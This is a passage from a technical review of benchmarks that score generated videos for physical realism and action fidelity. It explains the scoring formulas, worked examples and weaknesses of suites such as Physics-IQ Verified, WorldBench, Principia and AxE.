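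Frozen videos do badly on Physics-IQ, but not on the quality scores and violation lists of earlier suites. They contain no motion, so all three overlaps are zero whenever something moves in the recording.

### What Physics-IQ Verified changed

When Rädsch and colleagues checked the 198 test clips, they found unclear prompts for 69 and stray movement in 59. One original prompt described a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck but didn't indicate its speed. In one model's video, the ball stopped before reaching the duck, which is a reasonable reading of the prompt. The new prompt specifies that the ball rolls straight out and hits the duck.

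Most of the stray movement came from equipment, such as the mechanical grabbers that released many of the falling objects. The grabbers' movement showed up brightly in the motion masks, so a model could lose points for failing to predict what a grabber would do after letting go. The repaired recordings freeze the whole picture once the experiment is over, or only the area around the equipment while the experiment continues.

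The third repair was to the formula. The original averages over the whole dataset before dividing, so nobody can see which clips a model failed, and experiments whose two takes differ a lot count for less. The new formula scores each clip separately and gives each metric a quarter of the weight:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{pixel}}}{v_{\text{pixel}}}\right) + \sum_{k}\min\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right]$$

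The sum runs over the three overlaps. The table shows the effect of the new prompts alone and of all three repairs together. Each score is the average of four runs.

| Model | Original | New prompts only | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 32.1 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 27.8 | 29.1 |
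| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 25.3 | 26.5 |

New prompts doubled Sora 2's score, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement, so much of its original deficit was unrelated to physics. Wan 2.2 is the only model whose score fell. With the original prompts, removing the stray movement alone lowered its score from 35.4 to 31.1, so part of its lead came from matching movement that wasn't part of the experiment. The new formula raised every model's score but did not change their ranking.

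A drawback of the new formula is that it again gives frozen videos some credit. Suppose the pixel error between a frozen clip and the recording is three times the error between the two real takes. The overlap metrics still score zero, but the pixel metric, which makes up a quarter of the total, gives a third of its points, or about 8 out of 100. That isn't negligible when real models score between 25 and 35.

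A score from this benchmark also needs the date the clips were generated, because a model's score can change over time. Rädsch and colleagues report that one set of Sora 2 clips from October 2025, shortly after its release, scored 42.8 on the original benchmark. With the same prompts, the score was 13.5 by December and 12.7 in April 2026. They confirmed the drop but didn't identify a cause. The October score would have put Sora 2 first in the original column of the table instead of last.

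The official evaluator handles several of the problems with clip length and resolution. According to *Get the Next Moment Right* (2026), it scores only the first five seconds, uses recordings at the model's own frame rate, and resizes everything to 960 × 540 pixels. Scores are still comparable only if they cover the same clips. *MotionCore* (2026), which presents a method for improving the motion of solid objects, uses 81 of the 198 clips, so its results shouldn't go in a table beside scores on the full set. *GEOPHYS* (2026) uses the original Physics-IQ to test a method for choosing the best of several generated clips, so its scores reflect the selection method as well as the generator.

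### WorldBench: one concept at a time

If a model does badly on a scene in which a ball rolls down a ramp, disappears behind a box and knocks over a vase, the score doesn't show which part went wrong. Upadhyay and colleagues designed WorldBench's scenes so that each one tests mainly one idea. The first part of the suite covers four:

- Motion, with bouncing balls and objects that fall or fly into each other.
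- Object permanence, with objects that pass behind a wall or columns and should reappear.
- Support, with dominoes, a table edge, and a ball that rolls down a ramp into a block.
- Scale, with objects that should grow or shrink as they approach or recede from the camera.

Of the 469 videos in this part, 425 are simulated and 44 are real. A program called SAM 2 outlines each object in the model's continuation, and the score is the average overlap between those outlines and the true ones.

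The Cosmos models did best when an object passed behind thin columns, with overlaps of 0.48 to 0.74. They did worst on scenes such as two balls bouncing one behind the other (0.14 to 0.21). Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that models handle long interactions better than short ones, but the metric may explain part of the difference. If a ball 20 pixels wide moves 20 pixels per frame, a prediction that is one frame late has no overlap, while the same delay hardly affects the score for a slow object. An object that changes shape also loses overlap, even if it moves correctly. So even when a scene isolates one concept, its score also depends on the object's speed and whether it keeps its shape.

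The second part of WorldBench measures physical constants. It has 279 videos of objects falling or flying through the air, steel balls sinking through glycerine, corn syrup or honey, and blocks sliding down ramps covered with different materials. Upadhyay and colleagues filmed 234 of them and simulated the rest.

To convert pixels to metres, the researchers put a checkerboard of known size in the background of the filmed scenes and kept each object at a fixed distance from the camera. SAM 2 tracks the object, and a curve fitted to its positions gives its acceleration, *a*. For a falling object, *a* should be 9.81 m/s². For a block on a ramp at angle θ, the friction coefficient is

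$$\mu = \frac{g\sin\theta - a}{g\cos\theta}$$

A block that accelerates at 2 m/s² down a 30° ramp has a friction coefficient of (4.9 − 2)/8.5, or 0.34. For the sinking balls, the software measures the steady speed and calculates the liquid's viscosity, which is inversely proportional to that speed. If a ball sinks twice as fast as it should, the calculated viscosity is half the correct value.

The method works well on real footage. It measured free-fall acceleration as 9.78 m/s² and the viscosity of honey as 13.8 pascal-seconds, close to honey's true value of 14.1. On generated videos, the results vary widely. The table gives the average free-fall acceleration, and the spread between videos, for four models that received a clip as input.

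| Model | Filmed scenes (m/s²) | Simulated scenes (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-1 autoregressive (5B) | 4.2 ± 3.7 | 10.8 ± 2.9 |
| Cosmos-2 (2B) | 8.9 ± 4.8 | 4.3 ± 5.1 |
| Cosmos-2 (14B) | 8.4 ± 3.5 | 4.2 ± 6.7 |
| Cosmos-2.5 (2B) | 4.8 ± 4.5 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |

A model can average near 9.81 m/s² without having learned gravity. If half the objects fell at 5 m/s² and the other half at 14.6, the average would still be 9.8, so the spread is at least as informative as the average. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly on real and simulated scenes, but the individual models here don't. The two Cosmos-2 models are close to the right value on filmed scenes and far from it on simulated ones, and the other two show the opposite pattern.

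Image-to-video models did worse. On simulated free fall, Kling 3.0 averaged 5.8 m/s², Runway Gen-4.5 and Wan 2.2 averaged 1.2, and CogVideoX averaged slightly below zero, meaning its objects accelerated upwards on average. Upadhyay and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about time in a single frame. A single frame doesn't show an object's starting speed, but that can't be the whole reason, because starting speed doesn't change the acceleration of a falling object. It also doesn't show how much time should pass between frames. If a model renders the fall at half speed, the measured acceleration is a quarter of the true value, or about 2.5 m/s². Some of the low results may therefore come from correct motion shown too slowly. Tests that use only ratios avoid this problem.

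Upadhyay and colleagues also tried a more lenient test, in which the model only has to put materials in the right order. They calculated how often a random clip with one material gives a higher friction coefficient than a random clip with another. Most models reliably gave rubber more friction than plastic, but their ordering of liquids by thickness was close to chance. The values for unusual materials such as honey were consistently too close to average, so running the models more often wouldn't fix the error.

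All of these results may be slightly optimistic because Upadhyay and colleagues tried several versions of the prompts and kept those that scored best on the benchmark, though they used the same prompts for every model.

### RigidBench: ten scores instead of one

*RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) compares generated videos with a 3D simulation. The test set has 100 examples, 20 for each of five tasks: an object falling, an object bouncing, two objects rolling down ramps and colliding, a ball hitting a row of objects, and an object falling onto a cluster. The model gets the first frame and a short description such as "an apple is dropping".

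Jain and Wu use ten separate measurements, which cover the path of each object, its shape and identity, the stability of the background and the similarity of the whole picture. They don't combine the measurements, and none of the eight models they tested leads on all ten. Wan 2.2 had the highest SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, at 0.925, and Seedance 2.0 Fast had the lowest, at 0.722. But Seedance 2.0 Fast had the smallest error in 3D paths, at 1.98 against Wan's 2.64. Across the eight models, higher similarity went with larger path errors, with a correlation of 0.89. Some of the models are versions of the same product, so the correlation may not hold for video models in general, but it is a good reason not to use image similarity as a substitute for checking motion.

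The 3D path errors look too large. The measure divides the typical position error by the distance that the objects travel, so a score of 2 means that the typical error is twice that distance. On the falling-object task, an object that hung in the air would score about 1 if the software measured its position perfectly. Every model did worse on that task than on any other, so its average there must be higher than its overall score. One likely reason for the large errors is that the software has to use ordinary video to estimate how far each object is from the camera. Jain and Wu acknowledge that tracking and depth errors limit accuracy, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how wrong any one of them is.

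They also trained Wan 2.2 on 5,000 simulated videos. This reduced its 3D path error by about a fifth and left SSIM almost unchanged, so a team that tracked only image similarity would have missed the improvement.

### When a different future is also possible

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a single recording shows only one outcome when several may be valid. The cup, for example, could have landed upright or on its side. Rädsch and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark can mark valid outcomes wrong. Jain and Wu likewise say their path scores measure agreement with one simulation, not physical plausibility in general, because the first frame doesn't show everything that affects the motion.

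One response is to control the scene so that little is left to chance. Giving the model more input helps. On Physics-IQ, VideoPoet scored 20.3 from a single frame and 29.5 from the full three seconds, and Lumiere rose from 19.0 to 23.0. Better prompt wording also helps, as with the tennis ball and the duck. Jain and Wu add the same instructions to every prompt, such as to keep the camera fixed, use natural speed and start the motion on the first frame. WorldArena, which compares the path of a robot arm with a recording, has an easier task in this respect because an arm that follows commands has fewer possible paths than a falling cup.

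Controlled filming does not make outcomes fully repeatable. Motamed and colleagues filmed two takes under identical conditions, and the movement in them overlapped by only 54% when timing was counted. Fully predictable scenes would also be a poor test for a model that has to predict how liquids spill or glass breaks.

Another reply is to film the event more than once. Physics-IQ has two takes, but it compares the generated clip with only the first and uses the second only to set the 100% level. This works on average under the original formula, but not under the Verified formula.

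Suppose the cup lands upright half the time and on its side half the time. Two clips with the same landing overlap by 0.9, and two with different landings overlap by 0.3. A perfect simulator would also produce each landing half the time. Its average overlap with the first take would be 0.6, the same as the second take's, so the original formula would give it full marks for overlap. The Verified formula divides clip by clip and caps each result at 1:

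| Second take matches the first | Simulated clip matches the first | Ratio of overlaps | Score after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 / 0.9 | 0.33 |
| No | Yes | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 |
| No | No | 0.3 / 0.3 | 1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the perfect simulator averages 0.83. The cap prevents lucky matches from offsetting unlucky ones. The size of the loss depends on the invented overlaps, but the simulator always loses some score when outcomes vary. This matters little while models score around 30, but it would matter a lot for one that approached 100. With many takes of each experiment, a scorer could compare the generated clip with the closest take. None of the four suites does this, probably because filming is expensive.

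The remaining option is to score only the part of the outcome that should be the same in every valid future. Physion++ does this by checking whether objects touch and ignoring their exact path. WorldBench does it by checking physical constants, so a ball can fly in any direction as long as gravity has the right strength. This scoring misses other errors. A model can get full marks on a yes-or-no question about contact even if the red object melts on the way to the yellow one. Yes-or-no scoring also needs many trials to tell two models apart, because with 192 trials the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is 3.6 percentage points.

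An easier compromise is to keep the overlap score and check what kind of error lowered it. *Get the Next Moment Right* compared 100 clips from each of two models with the Physics-IQ Verified recordings, and counted errors of speed and position only if the right event happened. A ball that moves in a circle when it should roll straight is an event error. A ball that rolls straight but stops a little early is a position error, and the clip may still show a valid future. Testers could check a sample of their own low-scoring clips in the same way before concluding that a model gets the physics wrong.

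## Measuring whether a video obeys physical laws

A law test compares a video with an equation, so it needs no recording of the real event. The comparison is difficult because laws of motion use metres and seconds, while a generated video contains only pixels and frames. Nobody can look up how many metres a pixel covers, because the scene and camera never existed, and a file that plays at 24 frames per second may show a fall in slow motion. WorldBench gets the scale in metres from a checkerboard in the filmed background. Another option is to test a ratio in which the unknown scales cancel.

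### Ratios that need no metres or seconds

Suppose a ball leaves the ground at speed *v* and angle θ and lands at the height it started from. Its greatest height *H* and its range *R* are

$$H = \frac{v^2\sin^2\theta}{2g}, \qquad R = \frac{2v^2\sin\theta\cos\theta}{g}$$

Dividing a thrown ball's maximum height H by its range R gives H/R = (tan θ)/4, where θ is the launch angle. Launch speed and gravity cancel, and so does the size of a pixel, because both lengths come from the same picture. At 45°, the height should be a quarter of the range. A ball that rises 120 pixels and lands 400 pixels away has a ratio of 0.30, which is too high for a 45° throw. The expected ratio changes with the launch angle, and a correct throw at 40° gives 0.21.

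The period of a pendulum with a small swing is T = 2π√(L/g), where *L* is its length. The mass of the bob doesn't appear, so a heavy and a light pendulum of equal length should have equal periods. The software can count both periods in frames, because the duration of a frame cancels in their ratio. For pendulums of different lengths, the squared ratio of the periods should equal the ratio of the lengths.

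A wheel that rolls one full turn without slipping covers a length of ground equal to its circumference, so its centre moves 2πR, where *R* is now the wheel's radius. If the turn takes time *T*, the wheel's speed is v = 2πR/T and its angular speed is ω = 2π/T, which gives v = ωR. In a video, a wheel with a radius of 40 pixels that turns 0.1 radians per frame should move 4 pixels per frame, so one that moves 6 is slipping.

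A test can't check any quantity that cancels out. The path of a 45° throw has the same shape on the Moon as on Earth, so a video in steady slow motion passes all three tests.

### How the Last Exam scores a video

Gao and colleagues designed *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* around relations of this kind. Its 40 tasks fall into nine categories:

- throws, falls and collisions
- rolling, friction and balance
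- pendulums
- light and shadows
- liquids at rest and floating objects
- freezing and melting
- electricity and magnetism
- sand and draining funnels
- surface tension and thick liquids

Some tasks check only a direction, for example that liquid climbs higher in a narrow tube than in a wide one.

All 1,280 videos from the eight models go through the same steps. The model receives the first frame and a prompt that describes the experiment. SAM 2 outlines the objects in the finished video, and a second program, CoTracker3, follows individual points on them. Code written for each task turns these tracks into a quantity such as a period or an angle. The gap between that quantity and the law's prediction is the residual, *e*. For most tasks the scorer then calculates

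$$s = \frac{1}{1 + |e|/a}$$

where *a* is an error scale that Gao and colleagues chose for each measurement. An error as large as *a* gives a score of 0.5. The physics score *P* is 100 times the average of a task's indicators. Fifteen tasks have one indicator and 25 have two.

A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, separately gives each video a consistency score *C* from 0 to 100. It checks whether objects keep their identity and whether the event that the test needs is visible. The final score is

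$$S = \begin{cases} 0.15\,C + 0.85\,P & \text{if } C \geq 80 \\ 0.15\,C & \text{if } C < 80 \end{cases}$$

Suppose a video shows two pendulums, one twice as long as the other. The longer one's period should be √2, or about 1.41, times the shorter one's, but in the video it is only 1.2 times. Then e = 1.2²/2 − 1 = −0.28, and with a = 0.20 the indicator is 1/(1 + 1.4), or about 0.42. If this were the task's only indicator, a video with C = 90 would score 13.5 + 35.4, or about 49, and one with C = 79 would score about 12.

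Unlike this example, the actual task divides the short pendulum's values by the long one's, which changes the same clip's error to +0.39 and its indicator to 0.34. It also has a second indicator, which measures how steady each pendulum's period is from swing to swing. A clip with perfectly steady swings but the wrong effect of length would get a physics score of 67 and, with C = 90, a final score of about 70.

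### Strict tasks and lenient tasks

The error scales vary so much that a score of 90 can mean quite different things on different tasks. The table lists the error size that halves the main indicator and the average final score of the eight models.

| Task | What should hold | Error that halves the main indicator | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free fall | Speed rises by equal amounts in equal times | 10% variation in the rises | 26.6 |
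| 45° throw | Height is a quarter of the range | 0.10 in the ratio | 17.7 |
| Pendulums of unequal length | Squared period ratio equals length ratio | 20% | 48.0 |
| Rolling sphere | v = ωR | 25% | 36.0 |
| Light reflection | Light leaves a mirror at the angle it arrived | 90° | 33.7 |
| Freezing water | Ice is 9% taller than the water was | 1.0 in the height ratio | 49.0 |
| Communicating vessels | Liquid stands at the same level in both arms of a tube | A difference as large as the frame's height | 96.5 |

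Free fall is a strict task. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, but the average total score was 26.61, and nearly 15 of those points came from consistency. The average physics score was about 14. A clip that scored 14 on both indicators would have errors of about 60%.

The communicating-vessels task is scored leniently. All eight models scored above 93, but a clip can score 96 even when the liquid in one arm settles a tenth of the picture's height above the liquid in the other. That error is obvious to a viewer, yet it lowers the main indicator only to 0.91. The freezing task is just as lenient. If the water never freezes, its height stays at 1.00 times the original instead of rising to 1.09, and the physics score is still about 96.

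In another task, a board tilts until two blocks slide off. Under the scoring rules, both indicators get 0.7 if neither block moves. A still clip with full marks for consistency would score 74.5, more than the 66.0 that Seedance 2.5, the best model overall, scored on this task.

Seedance 2.5 leads the benchmark with an average of 57.76 out of 100. MiniMax H3 follows with 54.89, and CogVideoX 1.5 is last with 18.81. Because strict and lenient tasks count equally in these averages, the results for individual tasks are more informative. On the task where two charged balls should repel each other, Seedance and H3 scored above 97, and no other model scored above 15.

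All eight models scored zero for physics on a test in which a piece of floating ice melts with a stone frozen inside. While the ice holds the stone up, the two displace their combined weight in water. Once the ice melts, the stone sinks and displaces only its own volume, so the water level should drop. Some of the zeros may be measurement failures, because the scorer also gives zero when it can't detect a change in level.

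To check the scorer, Gao and colleagues ran it on 480 animations drawn directly from the equations, with the consistency check turned off. The animations averaged 97.53, so the scorer rarely penalises correct motion in a clean picture. It also agrees with human raters almost as often as they agree with each other. The animations don't test whether the scorer penalises wrong motion, which it hardly penalises on the lenient tasks.

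### The cliff at 80

A physically perfect video scores 97 if the judge model rates its consistency at 80, but only 12 if the rating is 79. A score of 12 is lower than the 15 given to a video with no correct physics and full marks for consistency.

A check like the consistency score is necessary because a video in which nothing happens can get a high physics score on this benchmark, as it can on WorldModelBench. Wan 2.2's freezing clips have an average physics score of 95.76, almost the same as a motionless glass of water would get. The judge gave all of them zero for consistency, probably correctly, so their final score is 0.00.

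The exact threshold matters less than the example suggests. Most of the published consistency averages, each over four clips, are close to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, as one would expect if the judge scored almost every clip either very low or very high. In practice, the check is a yes-or-no verdict from a judge model, although the benchmark was designed to keep judge models out of the physics measurement.

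That verdict affects the ranking. VBVR-Wan2.2, a version of Wan 2.2, has a higher average physics score than Cosmos 3 Super (37.5 against 35.4) but a lower final score (37.8 against 42.5), because the judge accepted fewer of its videos. Across all models, 89.4% of videos passed on the 15 easiest tasks and 56.9% on the ten hardest, so a low score on a hard task often means that the experiment never took place in the video.

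A tester can avoid the sudden change in score at the cutoff by multiplying the physics score by C/100 instead of counting it either fully or not at all. The pendulum clip in the example would then score about 40 at both C = 79 and C = 80. Publishing the physics score and the share of accepted videos separately is still useful because they help identify different faults.

### Comparing two objects in the same scene

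When a video shows a single block sliding down a ramp, almost any acceleration could be right, because the friction is unknown. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi et al., 2026) therefore puts two objects in every scene and tests the relation between them. For example, two blocks of different mass but the same material should take the same time to slide down identical ramps.

The benchmark covers eight kinds of mechanics: free fall, bouncing, friction, rolling, throws, collisions, pendulums and springs. Its 529 scenes come from 401 filmed set-ups, some of which the researchers also edited to give new backgrounds and lighting. The model receives a first frame and a prompt, and SAM 3 tracks the objects in the video it generates. For most of the eight, the law supplies two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

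$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

If one block arrives after 20 frames and the other after 30, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. For throws and collisions, a simpler test checks whether the right object travels further.

The best of six models, the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2, averaged 0.419, although all six score around 0.8 on VBench. Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.409 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.379. Real recordings scored between 0.88 and 1.00, so measurement error explains little of the gap.

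A low Principia score can reflect a basic failure of motion rather than a subtle physics error. Thozhiyoor and colleagues give zero to any clip in which the objects don't move in roughly the right direction. On collisions, no model scored above 0.074, although guessing which block moves further would be right about half the time, so the models must be failing at something more basic than that comparison. In some clips, the balls jump onto the blocks without pushing them.

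High scores can also be misleading. The models did best on friction and rolling, but a generator could score well on both tests by giving the two objects the same motion, without having learned either law. In the friction test, the blocks should arrive together. In the rolling test, the correct times for a solid and a hollow cylinder differ by at most about 15%, so a video in which they arrive together still scores at least 0.93.

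### Measuring the constant itself

A ratio test can't detect gravity that is too weak. To detect it, a tester has to work out the actual strength of gravity in the video, which requires knowing more about the scene.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran real experiments in 22 families for *GAUGE*, from bouncing balls to twisted foam, mainly to test physics simulators. Sixteen infrared cameras recorded the motion to within a millimetre, and the team measured the objects' mass, size, friction and bounciness. *GAUGE* tests video models on five tasks with rigid objects: a cube on a slope, a cube on a turntable, a bouncing ball, a Newton's cradle and a pendulum. The software can convert pixels to metres because the tracked object's real size is known and the object stays at about the same distance from the camera.

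Wang and colleagues score whether a motion follows the right kind of curve separately from whether its period or acceleration is correct, and the two scores often differ. In videos from Wan 2.2 and Genie 3, a pendulum's swing fitted the expected curve almost perfectly (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit), but the periods were 1.93 and 1.90 seconds, compared with 1.06 for the real pendulum. For the falling ball, the version of Cosmos 3 Super that best matched the expected curve produced an acceleration of 0.088 m/s², less than 1% of the real 9.81. The highest acceleration from any of the six models was 1.84 m/s², from Seedance 2.0.

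Slow playback could explain some of these numbers, as it could for WorldBench's falls. Seedance's pendulum took 3.13 seconds per swing, about three times as long as it should. At a third of normal speed, a fall appears to have a ninth of the real acceleration, or about 1.1 m/s², the same order of magnitude as Seedance's 1.84 m/s². Slow playback can't explain Genie 3's results, because its pendulum took less than twice as long as it should have, but its ball had an acceleration of about zero.

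*Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether objects in generated videos fall too slowly only because the playback is slow. It compares two balls dropped from different heights. In most generators, the balls fell about as slowly as they would on the Moon or Mars. If slow playback were the only fault, the two balls would still fall the same distance in the same time. In most models they didn't, so the motion itself was also wrong.

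### Asking for a particular value

A model could have the wrong default gravity and still respond correctly to a request for more or less of it. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tests this with simple drawn scenes: a thrown disk, a damped pendulum, a bouncing ball, a mass on a spring and a block on a slope. Together these have six adjustable constants. The model receives a first frame and a prompt describing the physics, such as very strong gravity like Jupiter's. Software tracks the object, fits the law to its path and calculates the constant from the fit. It rejects clips that fit the law poorly (R² below 0.8).

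Plotting the recovered values against the requested ones gives a slope of 1 if the model's videos match the request and 0 if the request has no effect. Videos straight from the simulator gave a slope of 1.0001, so the measurement works. On the thrown disk, the three open models gave slopes of −0.015 (LTX-Video), 0.070 (CogVideoX) and −0.025 (DynamiCrafter).

The recovered values often depended on the seed. With one seed, CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² whether the request was for 5 or 15, and with another seed it produced about 7.1. Khanbayov and Kurban found strong evidence of this dependence in five of the eight combinations of model and constant that had enough usable clips. As with WorldBench's averages, the mean of the two gravity values, 9.3, is close to Earth's gravity although neither value is, so testers should publish results for each seed.

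The study tested only three models, all older releases. The clips it measured were at most 24 frames long, and the drawn scenes look unlike most training footage. It could not measure any clips in ten of the 18 combinations, partly because DynamiCrafter's 16-frame clips are too short to show a full swing.

*PhysResponse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark that covers current models and more complicated scenes. It simulates 20 kinds of everyday interaction, such as a book sliding into a can. To measure a generated clip, it replays the same scene in the simulator with many values of one setting and finds the value whose motion best fits the clip. The other settings have to stay fixed because different causes can produce the same motion. For example, a block sliding on a level table decelerates at μg, the friction coefficient times gravity. A deceleration of about 2 m/s² fits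 normal gravity with a friction coefficient of 0.2 and half of normal gravity with a coefficient of 0.4 equally well.

Across ten models, the lowest typical error for any model was 73.5% for gravity, 68.7% for friction and 53.5% for starting speed. Physically correct videos measured with the same software had errors of 3.6%, 1.4% and 1.1%. The models' figures understate their errors, because they come from only the tenth of the clips in each scene that gave the clearest measurements. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, an object in one MiniMax H3 clip accelerated downward at 11.8 m/s², faster than it would on Earth.

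*PhysResponse* also has pairs of scenes in which a small change reverses the outcome. For example, a faster book tips a can onto a shelf and a slower one doesn't. The best model got both scenes in a pair right 42.1% of the time. When the prompt didn't describe the outcome, no model exceeded 12%. A correct outcome is weak evidence that the underlying physical values are correct. In 929 of 2,385 measurements of gravity, the event was correct but the gravity was far off.

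| Benchmark | What it measures | Physics covered | Correct videos | Best generated result | Clip it can't measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Exam | Ratios and directions within a scene | Nine categories, including light, melting and magnetism | 97.5 of 100 | 57.8 of 100 | Usually zero for physics |
| Principia | Relation between two objects | Eight kinds of mechanics | 0.88 to 1.00 | 0.419 | Zero if the direction is wrong |
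| PhysWeep | Requested against recovered constant | Five simple mechanical systems | Slope of 1.0001 | Slopes near 0 on the thrown disk | Left out, with the share published |
| GAUGE | Form and size of the motion, in metres and seconds | Five rigid-object tasks for video models | 9.81 m/s² in a fall | 1.84 m/s² | Listed as missing |
| PhysResponse | Gravity, friction and speed, by simulated replay | 20 everyday interactions | Errors of 1% to 4% | Errors of 54% to 74% | Counts as a 100% error |

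The Last Exam is the best choice for breadth because it is the only one of the five benchmarks that covers more than mechanics. GAUGE suits uses that need correct speeds and distances, such as robotics. PhysResponse is more useful than PhysWeep for testers who plan to vary the physics through the prompt, because it includes current models.

### Camera, time and tracking

A ratio cancels the scale of the picture only if the scale is the same for both measurements. If a distant camera films a physically correct 45° throw from 30° off a side-on view, the range looks 13% shorter but the height doesn't change. The ratio of height to range rises from 0.25 to 0.29, and the Last Exam's main indicator drops from 1 to 0.72. Ratios of periods don't have this problem, because the camera angle doesn't change the number of frames in a swing.

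Camera movement also disturbs some measurements. Thozhiyoor and colleagues added artificial pans and zooms to their real recordings, and scores barely changed for seven of the eight kinds of scene. For throws, a 10% pan to the left cut the score from 1.000 to 0.417 because it made one ball's flight look shorter than the other's. Because they added the movement to finished footage, the test doesn't cover the changes in perspective that a camera moving through a room would cause.

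A video that speeds up or slows down partway through can make correct motion look wrong. A falling object should cover distances in the proportion 1:3:5 over three equal intervals. If the last third of a correct fall plays at half speed, the proportion becomes 1:3:2.25, and the Last Exam's indicator for it drops to 0.20. Gao and colleagues ask for steady time in their prompts, but the generated video may still change speed. Two pendulums swinging side by side are a safer test, since any change of speed affects both.

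Tracking fails when objects blur, merge or vanish. Human viewers of the *PhysResponse* clips judged 96% of MiniMax H3's clips measurable, but only 23% of CogVideoX 1.5's. The software agreed with them on 74% of clips, so it often misjudges which clips it can measure. As with refused prompts, the score depends on whether unmeasurable clips count as zero or are left out of the average, so a tester should publish the share of measurable clips alongside the score, as Khanbayov and Kurban do.

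Some tests also don't check what caused an event. In one Last Exam task, a magnet drops through a coil connected to a lamp, and its motion should light the lamp. The scorer checks that the magnet enters the coil and that the lamp is lit at that moment. A video in which the lamp is on from the start can therefore get full marks for physics, even though the magnet has no effect. A checklist like PhyWorldBench's, or a person watching a sample of the high-scoring clips, would catch the error.

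## Testing whether the video follows the action

A video can obey every physical law and still show the wrong action. If the commands stop the gripper short of the cup, but the video realistically shows the gripper pushing the cup and the cup falling, the video passes a test of physical laws and matches its text prompt. Only a comparison with the commands reveals the error. Instruction following means that the event in the text prompt happens, while action fidelity means that the video shows the result of the specific control signal the model received.

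A model can do well at following instructions and badly at following actions. In the WorldArena tests by Shang and colleagues, Veo 3.1 had the highest instruction-following score of 14 models, 0.93 out of 1, but nine of the others kept the robot arm closer to its recorded path. CtrlWorld, which takes the arm's commands as input, scored 0.73 for instructions and came closest to the recorded path. The result is not a fault in Veo, which received only text that doesn't specify a path, but it shows that a good instruction score can't replace an action test.

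### Grading against a written instruction

In WorldModelBench, Li and colleagues grade instruction following on four levels:

- Level 0: the subject is missing or stays still.
- Level 1: the subject moves but does the wrong thing. For example, a car turns right when the prompt asks for a left turn.
- Level 2: the subject starts the right action but doesn't finish it. For example, a hand moves towards a shoulder without touching it.
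- Level 3: the subject completes the action.

The scale separates a frozen video from one that shows the wrong action, which a yes-or-no question about the prompt would not do. An average score hides such differences. A model averages 2.0 if it leaves every action unfinished, or if it completes two-thirds of the actions and produces frozen videos for the rest. Testers should therefore publish the share of clips at each level.

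In the 2025 human ratings, model averages ranged from 1.33 to 2.36. Three model families had both a text-only version and one that also takes a first image, and the text-only version scored higher in all three. The gap was largest for CogVideoX, at 2.11 versus 1.89. Li and colleagues attribute the gaps to insufficient tuning of the image versions. It may also be easier to generate a scene that suits the action than to start from a fixed one.

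A text grade can't measure amounts such as distance and duration. If the prompt is "push the cup to the left", a video earns level 3 whether the cup moves five centimetres or fifty, and whether the push takes one second or four. These differences matter to a robotics team, though they may not matter to a film-maker.

### Comparing events with a recording

AxE, by Xu and colleagues, replaces the single grade with a list of events. A vision-language model lists each event in a clip with its start time, end time and description. It also flags uncertain claims, such as whether a hand has left the picture. A segmentation program then tracks the relevant object, and the model uses this evidence to revise its list. The same procedure runs on the generated video and on a recording of the real event.

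Two events match in time if the period they share is at least half of the period they cover together. A judge model then decides whether their descriptions report the same object, action, direction and outcome. The main score, Fidelity, is

$$\text{Fidelity} = 100 \times \frac{2M}{N_r + N_g}$$

where *M* is the number of events that match in both time and content, and *N* counts the events in the real (*r*) and generated (*g*) videos. Suppose the recording has three events and the generated video has four. If only one pair matches in both respects, Fidelity is 2/7, or 29. A frozen video has no events to match, so it scores zero.

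Wan 3.0, the best of 20 models, reached a Fidelity of 13.01. Among the 13 models that take only text and a first frame, 39% to 53% of events matched in time, but at most 26% of those also matched in content. In one clip, a hand touches every block in a row when it should push only the first.

Most of the recordings come in pairs, an original and a variant that changes something specific, such as the action, the objects or the camera. Xu and colleagues use the pairs to measure Stability, which is 1 when a model scores the same on both clips and 0 when it scores points on only one. If a model scores 40 on the original and 20 on the variant, its Stability is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67. No model exceeded 0.55 across all the pairs, so success with one action is weak evidence of success with a slightly different one.

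Xu and colleagues also ran an existing automatic score for how well a video matches its prompt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 13 models all scored between 2.93 and 3.01, although their Fidelity ranged from 1.48 to 13.01, so the prompt score didn't help in choosing among them.

Fidelity also penalizes valid performances whose timing differs from the reference. On the extended version of WBench, which uses the written instruction as the reference instead of a recording, Kling 4.0's Fidelity rises from 12.26 to 27.80. The tasks differ too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the stricter reference from that of harder scenes.

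AxE is mainly a test of instruction following, because even the models that receive a camera path get the person's action as text. Following the camera path didn't help with the action. Evoke-Turbo had the smallest camera error of the seven camera-controlled models and the lowest Fidelity (0.68) of all 20 models.

### Recovering the camera's path

A camera command is easier to check than an arm command because the whole picture shifts when the camera moves. Software can estimate the camera's position and direction in each frame from those shifts, and the scorer compares the estimated path with the commanded one.

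As in law tests, the video doesn't reveal the scale, so benchmarks test the direction or shape of a movement and ignore its distance.

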